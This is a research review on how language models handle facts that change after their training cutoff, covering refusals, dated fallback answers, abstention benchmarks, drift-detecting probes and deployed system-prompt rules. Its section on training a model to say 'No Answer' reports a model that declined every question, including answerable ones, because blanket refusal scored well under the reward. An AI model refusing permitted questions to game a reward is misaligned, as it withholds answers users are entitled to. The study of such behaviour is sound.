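Refusals account for much of the improvement in the smaller models. After finetuning, Ministral gave no answer to 62% of the questions about places and answered fewer of them correctly than before. Its score still rose because its errors fell from 56% to 6%. Without the penalty for errors, finetuning lowers the score for places in all four models. The experiment supports combining less precise answers with refusals, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

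The rule of 16 out of 20 also fits some levels of precision better than others. With a penalty of 1, a year must be right 65% of the time to score better than a refusal, but a century must be right 85% of the time because a correct one scores so little. A higher threshold for vaguer answers would match the utility score better, if agreement between samples is a fair estimate of accuracy.

When Gemma's samples agreed, they were often wrong. All 20 put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, but he was born in 1893. The finetuned model also gave 1898. Because Gemma's samples agreed so often, only 105 of its 4,339 training targets for dates and places were refusals, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM.

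### New kinds of question

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on four kinds of questions that they had left out of training: who wrote a work, who owns something, who a person is married to, and which record label represents an artist. Before finetuning, Qwen named the wrong person as the actor Paul Gross's spouse. After finetuning, it correctly answered "a Canadian actress and producer".

An automatic judge accepted correct answers at any level of precision. After finetuning, accuracy rose from 7% to 38% for LFM, from 12% to 36% for Ministral, from 20% to 53% for Qwen and from 25% to 36% for Gemma. But Gemma's refusals fell from half of these questions to 3%, and its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%.

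If every correct answer earns a point, however vague, and every error loses a point, Gemma's average falls from 0.02 to −0.25. The other three models improve, but only Qwen ends above zero, at 0.09. Gemma and the other two would have scored higher by refusing every question.

On these questions and on two other benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, all four models were still more likely to give a less precise answer when the original model had been less confident. Their tendency to refuse carried over less well. LFM refused 30% of the questions about dates but only 13% of the new ones, and Ministral's rate fell from 20% to 5%.

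### Long answers from stronger models

Two studies of long answers include more capable models. In both, a system splits an answer into claims and makes the doubtful ones less precise. This approach can be compared with deleting those claims.

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. A supported claim scored 1, a supported but less precise one 0.6, a deleted one 0 and an unsupported one −1. The unedited answers averaged 0.846 per claim. Deleting doubtful claims raised the average to 0.902, and making some of them less precise instead raised it slightly more, to 0.913. Refusing whole answers lowered the average to 0.607, because 92% of the original claims were supported.

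In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found a larger advantage over deletion. When both methods kept the same amount of information, theirs had an error rate on biographies about a fifth lower on average across five models, with the largest improvement for GPT-5.2. But when language models judged which answer would be more useful, they preferred GPT-5.2's original answer in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited one in only 3. For the four weaker models, they preferred the edited answer in 55 of 80 pairs and the original in 9. GPT-5.2's original answers were often about as accurate as the edited ones and had more detail, so editing them had less benefit. Vaguer answers may therefore become less useful as models improve, at least on questions with fixed answers.

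### Less precise answers and older answers

A precise answer implies the less precise one, so removing detail from a true answer can lose useful information but can't make the answer false. For example, if Bils was born on December 1, 1958, then Bils was born in 1958. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes this in terms of the possible states of the world that an answer allows. A vaguer answer allows more of them, and a refusal allows all of them.

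Going back to an older answer without giving its date can do that, so these experiments don't support giving undated older answers. The comparable response includes the date, as in "C, in 2022".

Even then, adding "in 2022" to C's name introduces a detail that might be wrong, whereas shortening a date of birth to the year removes one. Models often got start dates wrong in Kim, Wang and colleagues' tests.

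The answers also differ in value. "1958" narrows down the answer, as "Somewhere in the South of France" does in Grice's example, while "C, in 2022" may only be a starting point for finding it. We therefore can't use the 0.54 that Ellinger and Groh give for a correct year to value an older answer given with its date.

Agreement between samples is also less useful for facts that change. Suppose D took office after the model's cutoff and all 20 sampled answers are C. DRAG would return "C", and Ellinger and Groh's procedure would train the model to give that answer without a date. If the samples were split between B and C, DRAG might return "a politician" or refuse, but it wouldn't return "C, in 2022".

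Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* that a model's stated confidence should mean only that it would probably give the same answer again. They call confident errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can correct. Naming C as the current holder is such a mistake, and confidence measures generally do not detect it.

The experiments included some facts that can change, such as owners, spouses and record labels. But GRANOLA-EQ's answer keys have no dates, so they can't be used to distinguish a former spouse from an invented one. Under Ellinger and Groh's instructions for detecting refusals, "As of my knowledge cutoff, he is still alive" counts as an answer. It would score −1 on a question about when someone died, even if the person died after the cutoff and the statement was therefore true.

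Their procedure could still help to train fallback if a developer applied the rule of 16 out of 20 to each year in the year-by-year search of adaptive finetuning, and trained the model to say "I don't know" when no year passed. None of the experiments described so far tested this. The developer would also need to check the model's answers against dated facts, to catch models that name C for every year.

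## Experiments on refusing to answer

The earlier expected-value example gave refusing a value of zero, which understates the case for it. If the model answers "I don't know", readers can't copy a name without its date, and the model can't get the date wrong. Refusing is also simpler, because the model only has to judge whether it knows the current answer. To fall back, it must also find the latest earlier answer it can support and a year when that answer was true.

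A refusal can also lead to a better answer, because an assistant with web search could respond to it by looking something up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, suggests that models that know little but seldom guess may suit such systems. "C, in 2022" could prompt a search too, but some users will stop there. Suppose looking up the post always gives D, worth 1, and half of users look it up after reading "C, in 2022". The other half get the 0.26 that the dated answer was worth in the example, so the average is 0.63. Refusing is then better if more than 63% of users look up the post after reading "I don't know". None of the experiments below measured how many do.

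All of this assumes that the model refuses when it should and answers when it can.

### Questions whose answers have changed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, along with ordinary ones that a model should answer. Some questions leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much medicine to give it, and others contain a false assumption. A category called "stale" covers questions about events after a model's training. The main score is recall, which measures how often a model abstains when it should.

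Much of the stale category comes from FreshQA. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its answer keys from October 28 and December 18, 2024, which they chose because the latest cutoff among their models fell between them. If the answer to a question had changed, a model was supposed to abstain.

This rule selects mostly for answers that change quickly. If a post gets a new holder every four years on average, the chance of a change within those seven weeks is about 3%, while for something that changes monthly it is about 80%. One question asks for the current audience score of a television series on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An old score is of little use here, so refusing is clearly better than falling back. We can learn much less from this category about questions like "Who holds the post?"

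Using the same two dates for every model also creates wrong labels. Suppose a model's cutoff is December 2023 and someone new took a post in March 2024. The two answer keys agree, so the question is labeled as answerable, even though the model could not have learned the answer. Abstaining then lowers the model's precision, the share of its abstentions that count as correct.

Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" broadly, to include answers with caveats. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge each response, and told it to count an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's cutoff as abstention when the question's answer changes with time. "C, as of 2022" would therefore probably count as abstention while "C" alone would not, although both would be wrong under FreshQA's scoring rules if D has taken over. The researchers also told the judge to ignore whether the answer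 is accurate, so "E, as of my last update" could count too. A high score can come from refusals, from fallback or from invented answers with a disclaimer.

The failures also include different kinds of error. When asked for the most recent president anywhere to run for re-election and lose, OLMo 7B named "President Hillary Clinton". This counts as the same failure as naming a president who did lose, but a few years before the most recent one.

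Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.95 on the full stale category, its highest in any of the six categories, compared with 0.79 on questions with unknown answers and 0.53 on those with false assumptions. On a smaller sample of the benchmark, its recall for stale questions was only 0.74. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the scores in this category being close to the maximum, but that doesn't explain a gap of 21 points. The smaller sample may have a different mix of questions, since the category also seems to include questions from a second dataset.

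The judge adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of responses, but its instructions include whether the model was supposed to abstain, which could bias its verdict towards that label.

The models that were more accurate on FreshQA tended to be worse at abstaining. This may reflect how readily each model answers rather than how much it knows. A model that adds a disclaimer to nearly everything will score well on the changed questions, but it may lose accuracy on the unchanged ones if the grader rejects its hedged answers. A model that always answers plainly will show the opposite pattern. No model could have known which answers would change in those seven weeks, so a model can catch them all only by hedging on every answer that might have changed. In a related experiment, instruction training made a version of Llama 3.1 abstain more often on time-sensitive questions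 that it should have answered.

Larger models weren't clearly better at abstaining. Average recall across all the datasets was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 405B. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Qwen 2.5 32B had an average recall of 0.71, while s1.1, a reasoning model built from it, had 0.43, although s1.1 had higher accuracy. Reasoning models often wrote down doubts while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer.

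A longer set of standing instructions did make models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. It told them not to guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to answer questions about past events as a well-informed person in December 2023 would. The second instruction could encourage the false dating described earlier, where a model that never learned of D answers "As of December 2023, C."

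All 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores are an outdated guide to current models, but the problems with the labels and the judge would affect newer models' scores too.

### Training a model to say "No Answer"

Zhou and colleagues used TimeQA, a set of about 20,000 questions about who or what held a position, title or relationship during a stated period. Some of these questions have no correct answer. When they asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, it named Pierre Fabre, who was married to her from 1968 to 1974.

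They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, in two stages. First they had OpenAI's o1 write out its reasoning for some of the training questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the small model to imitate it. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward described earlier. That reward is up to 2 for a correct answer, with partial credit for overlapping words, and 1 for a correct "No Answer".

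On the easier half of TimeQA, the trained model scored 43.4% on exact match and GPT-4o scored 40.0%. On the harder half, where questions use vaguer periods such as "early 1980s", they scored 35.8% and 30.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model on both halves. Some of the trained model's lead over GPT-4o probably comes from learning the dataset's answer format. Measured by word overlap, which is less strict about format, the lead is only about two points on the easier half and one on the harder half.

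The trained model also had a 20% higher rate of correct refusals on unanswerable questions than a version finetuned only on the questions and their correct answers. It still answered most of the unanswerable questions, as the first row below shows. The second row is for a model trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Both rows are for the easier half of TimeQA, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

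| Unanswerable share of training questions | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Exact match, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 38% | 9% | 43.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 11.2% |

The model trained on the balanced set declined every question. Zhou and colleagues explain that always declining is a simple behavior that training can reach quickly. It also scores fairly well under the reward. When half the questions are unanswerable, declining all of them scores 0.5 per question. To match that by answering every question, a model would need to be exactly right on half of the answerable ones, leaving aside partial credit, and the better model in the table was right on only 44%. When 12.4% are unanswerable, declining everything scores just 0.124, so even a weak model does better by answering. The reward has no penalty for a wrong answer beyond the lost chance of a point, so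 the mix of training questions largely determines how often the model refuses.

On the harder half of TimeQA, the model declined less often after reinforcement learning than after finetuning on answers alone, and it answered more of the questions that had no answer. Its refusals also did not carry over to other tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, the untrained model declined 83% of the unanswerable questions and 71% of the answerable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. After reinforcement learning on the easier half of TimeQA, it declined less than 1% of either. Finetuning on answers alone did better for a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, raising its refusals from 13% to 69% of the unanswerable questions, but also from 1% to 22% of the answerable ones.

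These experiments test reading more than memory, because the model received a text with each question. Without one, a model has no text to check for missing information and has to judge its own memory instead. GPT-4o scored only 21.6% on the easier half when answering from memory, compared with 11.2% for a model that always declines.

The reward would also give no credit for a true older answer to the question about Karina, such as "Nobody I can find, but her earlier marriage to Jean-Luc Godard ended in 1965", even though this is more informative than "No Answer".

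### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience gives a more recent picture. Jackson and colleagues, who work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built it from 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, with no search. The prompt tells them to give only the answer, and says that admitting they don't know is better than being wrong. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a refusal or a partly correct answer 0. The total runs from −100 to 100. A separate hallucination rate gives the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

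Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + refused)

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. By autumn 2026, refusing everything was no longer competitive. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, with 54 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

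The published scores and rates make it possible to work out roughly how two of these models reached their totals.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer: Gemini leads at a penalty of 1, but Claude leads when the penalty is below about 0.54. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would leave the two almost level.

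A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the revised test, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because it didn't reach the top three on total score. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model is too small to have known many of the answers, so it must have refused to answer almost all the other questions.

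A model can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. It does show that the loss of refusals Kirichenko and colleagues saw in reasoning models is not inevitable.

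AA-Omniscience covers facts in general, not just those that change. Each question has a single correct answer and includes any details needed to determine it, such as the version of a program. Fewer than 2% of the original questions were about information that first became available in 2025. A model may therefore refuse reliably on this benchmark and still name C as the current holder of a post, because it can have high confidence in C and no information that D has taken over.

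Under this grading, the score of an older answer also depends on its wording. In one of the grader's examples, a model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is correct. This response counts as not attempted. By the same rule, "I don't know who holds the post now, but C did in 2022" would probably score 0, while "C, in 2022" would probably score −1 if the key lists D, although both give the same name and year.

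### Comparing guesses, refusals and older answers

An experimenter could compare refusal with the alternatives by asking one model the same questions under different instructions: always name a current holder, refuse unless sure, fall back to the latest supported answer with its date, or choose among these. Comparing different models wouldn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the models also differ in what they know. The experimenter could then repeat the test with versions of the model trained for each policy, since training may improve how well a model follows an instruction.

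Each question would need a dated history of its answers, and the experimenter would have to check what each model knows for each year instead of applying one pair of dates to every model. The test should include questions whose answers have changed, questions whose answers haven't, and questions for which the model knows no answer from any year. The model should refuse to answer the last kind, but a model trained only to fall back may invent an answer.

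The proportions of changed and unchanged answers in the test matter as much as they did in Zhou and colleagues' training data. If every answer has changed, the bare answer "C" ranks last. If more than 70% are unchanged, it ranks first, because 0.7 was the threshold for leaving out the date in the earlier example. Reporting results separately for changed and unchanged answers would let a developer weight them by the proportions in real users' questions.

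The grader would have to record the name, the date and any disclaimer separately, so that an invented name gets no credit for having a disclaimer and a correct older answer gets the same score however the model phrases it.

The value of 0.4 is an assumption, and only an experiment with readers could replace it. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a guess, a refusal or a dated older answer, let them search, and then ask who holds the post now. They could judge each response by the share of people who name D, the share who confidently name someone else and the time people take. Refusing could be better even than dated answers that are always true. If half of the readers looked up the post after seeing "C, in 2022" and every search succeeded, refusing would be better once more than 70% looked it up after seeing "I don't know".

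## Whether models can tell that an answer is old

To answer "C, in 2022" instead of "C", a model needs some sign that C may have been replaced. Its confidence in C is a poor sign, because it can be just as high after D has replaced C. Elbadry and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the numbers that models compute while answering.

### Linear probes and AUROC

The numbers that a model's layers pass on for each word or part of a word are called its hidden state. Activation engineering alters these numbers, while a linear probe only reads them. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

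score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the values in the hidden state, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one "no". Researchers set the weights using examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. A probe this simple can compute very little, so if it labels the new examples accurately, the hidden state probably already contains the information in a readable form, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

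AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer has changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question whose answer hasn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are far too high or too low.

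### The questions and the answers

Elbadry and colleagues took dated histories from Wikidata of who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns something. They wrote 3,511 queries about 1,342 of these facts. Each query named a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" They gave the queries to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

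A fact has drifted for a model if the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer in April 2026, when the researchers copied the data. This label doesn't depend on whether the model ever learned the answer at the cutoff. For drifted facts, the researchers sorted wrong answers into three groups: the holder at the cutoff (C, if the cutoff is the end of 2022), earlier holders (A and B), and unrecorded names (such as E).

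| Model | Cutoff | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | Unrecorded name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral, 7B | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

Unrecorded names make up 72% of these wrong answers. The OLMo2 base models described at the start of this reference gave far more outdated answers than invented ones, but the 18 questions they were asked were about famous subjects such as the Olympics and the US presidency. Elbadry and colleagues also asked about little-known football clubs, and the models they tested often seem not to have known a holder from any year. In such cases the right response is a refusal. Gaps in Wikidata may also account for some of the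 unrecorded names.

When the models named a real former holder, they named the holder at the cutoff in 41 to 52% of cases, and often named someone earlier. These percentages are not fallback rates, because the models may never have learned who held the post at the cutoff, and picking at random between two known holders would give similar figures. The counts also don't measure how often a model passes over a later name that it knows.

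### Detecting that a fact has changed

The researchers trained a separate drift probe for each model, using the hidden state at the start of the model's answer. They trained on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest, keeping all queries about a fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't memorize the fact's label.

A probe could still score well just by reading the year in the query, because most queries about drifted facts concerned years after the cutoff. With all years included, AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers trained and tested only on years after each model's cutoff, it fell to between 0.80 for the larger Gemma model and 0.93 for Mistral. This restriction makes the year less informative but may not make it useless, since a fact could still be more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2024.

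Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged only 0.49 to 0.56 on the same task. They included the probability of the answer's words, the agreement between repeated samples, and probes trained to detect true statements. A developer therefore can't rely on these methods to catch an outdated answer. They weren't designed to detect drift, though, and may still work for their intended purposes.

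A model can't contain a report of a change that happened after its training data ended, so the drift probe must be forecasting from clues, such as how often the post changes hands or whether an election was due. The simplest forecasting rule applies the persistence formula to each post's past rate of change and uses no information from the model. This rule reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than any of the eleven methods, while the drift probe reached 0.905 on the same queries. The rule can't rank the 8% of queries about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. On those, it scored 0.500 and the probe scored 0.777.

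The hidden states therefore seem to contain more information than a rate of change. But the rule assumes a constant rate, and a rule that used the election calendar might narrow the gap.

Elbadry and colleagues compared pairs of models with different cutoffs to check that the probes weren't just reacting to the wording of a query. Suppose D took office after one model's cutoff and before the other's. Both models receive the same query, but the fact has drifted only for the older one. Across twelve pairs, the probe score was higher for the older model on 97.5 to 99.8% of such queries, even when the cutoffs were three months apart.

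This is good evidence that the score depends on the model, but the figures may be too high. One pair shared 985 queries, and a fifth of the dataset is only 702, so the probes may have been trained on some of the facts in this comparison. A probe that gave higher scores on every query would also pass this comparison. Running it again on facts that changed for neither model would rule that out.

The signal carried over to new kinds of fact. In an extended dataset with 18 kinds, probes trained on 17 of them averaged 0.82 on the one left out. Uncertainty about the cutoff also made little difference, which matters because stated cutoffs are unreliable. When the researchers trained probes only on facts whose label would be the same for any cutoff within a year of the stated one, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84. The probe did worse on facts with little dated text about them. It scored 0.945 on the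 quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and 0.782 on the quarter with the fewest.

### Changes before the cutoff

A drift probe doesn't flag every outdated answer. If D took office in early 2023 and the model's cutoff is the end of 2023, the fact hasn't drifted. A model that never learned about D will still answer C, and even a perfect drift probe wouldn't flag that answer.

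Elbadry and colleagues checked whether the probe was responding to old names in general by testing it on cases where the model named a past holder of a post that had not changed since the cutoff. In all six models, the probe's average score was negative in these cases and positive when the post had changed. This supports their interpretation of the probe, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to trigger fallback, because it would tend to miss old answers about posts that had not changed. The models wrongly named a past holder 1,903 times for such posts, against 850 times for posts that had changed, although some of the 1,903 answers were to queries about years before the cutoff.

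If a change happened before the training cutoff, a model may also have learned the new name and still answer with the old one. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect these conflicts, but their detector performed close to chance on subjects it hadn't been trained on.

### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

On facts that had drifted, Elbadry and colleagues trained another probe to separate earlier holders from unrecorded names. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. This probe could be more useful for fallback than one that detects drift, because the value of "C, in 2022" depends on q, the chance that C held the post, not on whether C still does. The model could refuse to answer when a probe identifies a name as invented.

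The evidence for this result is narrower than the range suggests. The researchers left out answers naming the holder at the cutoff, which are often the best ones to fall back to. Qwen gave only 18 answers that named an earlier holder, so its test set can have included only a few of them, and its score of 0.89 has a margin of error of 0.11. The probe may also be detecting how familiar the subject is, since models probably name real people for well-known posts and invent names for obscure ones. Familiarity would still be a useful guide to q, but it wouldn't help to choose between a real name and an invented one for the same post. The probe also doesn't give a year for the answer.

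### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

Even if hidden states contain a warning, the model does not always hedge. In 31% of the answers that named an earlier holder, the model was more confident than in the median correct answer, judged by how concentrated its probabilities were.

To find the reason, the researchers measured how much each layer's stored knowledge pushed the model towards its chosen word. The pattern was almost the same for outdated and invented answers, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.997. The hidden states distinguish the two kinds of answer, but the process that selects the word seems to work the same way for both.

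They also calculated the average difference between the hidden states that led to outdated answers and those that led to correct ones. Removing this direction changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and fewer than 10% of the answers from three other models, so these models hardly depend on it. Adding more of it made the outdated name less likely in all five models they tested, so it can still influence an answer.

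Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models store the signal but don't use it to produce the answer. Their evidence is indirect, because the direction they removed barely overlaps with the one the drift probe reads. Removing the probe's own direction would test the conclusion more directly. The models were also limited to 25 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room to express doubt.

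### Checking one answer in five

The drift probe could help decide which answers to look up. In a simulation, the researchers ranked each model's answers by different scores, checked the top 20% against Wikidata, and counted how many of the outdated facts were among them.

| Score used to choose answers | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Disagreement between samples | 24% |
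| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

Using the past rate of change requires no access to the model and finds about three quarters as many outdated facts as the probe. If a commercial model's hidden states are private, it may be the only one of the two methods that an outside developer can use. Real searches would find less than the table suggests, because the simulation always supplied the correct answer.

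The ranking is more reliable than the accompanying accuracy figures. Accuracy after checking was 76.5% with the drift probe and 71.7% with random choice. The 71.7% figure implies that about 65% of the answers were right before any checks, but by the published counts, less than a quarter of each model's responses were correct. The accuracy figures must cover a narrower set of queries or use a different standard.

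A model without search could add a date to its answer whenever the probe's score is high. This requires comparing a probability with a threshold, such as the 0.7 in the earlier example. The researchers trained the probe on equal numbers of drifted and stable queries, so its output would need adjusting to match how often answers really change.

### Asking the model directly

A model can also judge from the question alone whether the answer is likely to change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models ten examples and asked them to sort questions by whether their answers were stable or changing. Ten models beat random guessing, which has an F1 of 0.64 on this task, and the best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.88. The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much weaker guide, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35. Models can therefore recognize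 that a question is time-sensitive even when they are no less confident in their answer. They can use this to decide when to add a date, but it doesn't tell them which date is right.

Models may also retain some trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned a small Llama model on six sets of made-up names, one set after another. A linear probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. With two sets, they also trained the model to report which set a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on names not used in that training. The researchers don't claim that models use this information in ordinary answers.

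The trace would also be a poor substitute for a date, because an article published in 2024 can describe who held a post in 2010. It also weakens when the texts are mixed, as they are in pretraining. When the researchers trained the model further on all six sets together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%.

### Two versions of the current year

To judge how old an answer is, a model also needs to know the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two signs of this, the year a model gives when asked and the year implied by its verb tenses in the "In 2019 there" test described earlier.

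The year a model gives when asked the date and the year its verb tenses imply come from different stages of training. The implied year comes from pretraining, and in 13 base models it was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Base models give inconsistent answers when asked directly. Across ten wordings of the question, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction finetuning, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the finetuning data, its answer became 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

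A prompt also affects a model's stated year and its verb tenses differently. The researchers finetuned the small OLMo2 model with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that included the current year. They then changed that year to each one from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Results varied widely between models. Qwen3.5 27B, the best of the newer ones, stated the right year every time, and its tenses matched that year 53% of the time.

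The 1.7% match rate makes the problem look worse than it is for ordinary use, because people usually use a model within a few years of its cutoff. The rate comes from six matches across 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. The tense year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be among the 12 target years in that range, a success rate of half.

### Telling a model today's date

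These results suggest that a model can repeat today's date correctly and still write as if it were an earlier year. They don't show how the date affects its answers about facts that change over time, because neither task involves such facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested those separately, with the 18 questions mentioned above, but didn't give the models a date.

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's July 2025 merger of 63 provinces into 34, which put many addresses in a different province. At least 20 of the models knew about the merger, in that they could usually name the new province when the question mentioned it. But when the question didn't mention the merger, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers.

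In a follow-up on 80 addresses, the researchers put today's date in the system prompt of 12 models and turned off their step-by-step reasoning. Ten still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. For most models, putting the date in the question worked better. Seven of eight models never gave the old province alone when they could reason and the question began with "As of" and the date. These were single runs, and the researchers designed this part after seeing their first results.

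These models had learned the new answer but failed to use it, so they had no reason to fall back to the old one. If a model never learned about D, a date in the prompt can't supply the name, but it can help the model work out that its information about C is four years old. The date can also do harm if the model presents C as the current answer as of today's date.

Giving a model the date also has a small side effect on questions that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on such questions, changing only the date in the system prompt to try every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 7.8 on math problems, though a gap between the two most extreme of several hundred runs is bound to look large. No date was consistently better than another, and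 rewording the system prompt had an effect of similar size. These results are therefore a reason to keep the date fixed when comparing models, but not to withhold it from users' assistants.

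## What deployed assistants are told to do and what they do

Companies write standing instructions for assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, and some of these cover questions about the present. Anthropic publishes part of the system prompt for its Claude apps. The version dated November 9, 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and uses a template to fill in the current date and time. When a user asks about something like a current officeholder, Claude should give its most recent information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search.

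This is close to fallback. In the running example, Claude would name C and warn that C may have left, instead of guessing at a successor or refusing. Anthropic's *System Prompts* has longer versions of the same rule from February and April 2026, with elected officials as the example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (September 2026) also covers the case where the model has nothing to fall back on. If Claude has no real basis for a name or a figure, it should say that it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues' adaptive finetuning left out this option.

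### A warning without a year

Under Anthropic's rule, the assistant should warn that its answer may be outdated, but it doesn't have to say what year the answer was true. A reader told "C, though this may be outdated" can't tell whether C held the post last month or four years ago.

Another part of the same prompt could encourage the false dating described earlier. Anthropic tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone today, so Claude might answer "As of May 2026, C" even if it never learned that C left in March. Anthropic could avoid this by asking Claude to give the latest year for which it is confident that C held the post.

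On the date of that prompt, the cutoff was a little over five months old. If a post changes hands every four years on average, the chance of a change in that time is about 10%. For something that changes monthly, the chance is over 99%. Releasing new models often therefore makes the warning less important for most political offices. However, training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, so the model's information is often older than its cutoff date.

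### Exceptions to the rule

Anthropic asks for other responses in some situations. The table shows what Claude should do when it cannot search the web. The last row comes from the Fable 5.1 prompt and the others from the Opus 5 prompt.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| A question about a current officeholder | Latest answer from before the cutoff, a warning and a pointer to search |
| A user's claim about an event after the cutoff | Neither confirm nor deny it |
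| A question about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Confirm it, using a notice in the prompt |
| A question about the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child | No number from memory, and a pointer to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor |
| A request for a fact that the model has no basis for | Say that it doesn't know |

The rule on medicine is to refuse to answer from memory. Anthropic notes that a small error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers, so the penalty for a false answer is high, which is the reason given earlier for preferring refusal.

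Anthropic also corrects one outdated answer by hand. It tells Claude to refer people who need help with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because another organization, NEDA, has permanently disconnected its own. Knowing that the old number used to work would not help a person in distress. Developers can write such corrections for a few important facts, but not for every position that someone new takes over.

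The notice about Fable 5 deals with a different error, in which a model denies that a real event happened because it is missing from the training data. Anthropic suspended access to the model on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so the company describes them in the prompt and tells Claude not to deny that the suspension happened. The instruction suggests that Anthropic considered a denial likely enough to guard against, though it isn't evidence that Claude had made one. The company adds that things may have developed since it wrote the notice, so the notice should also be dated.

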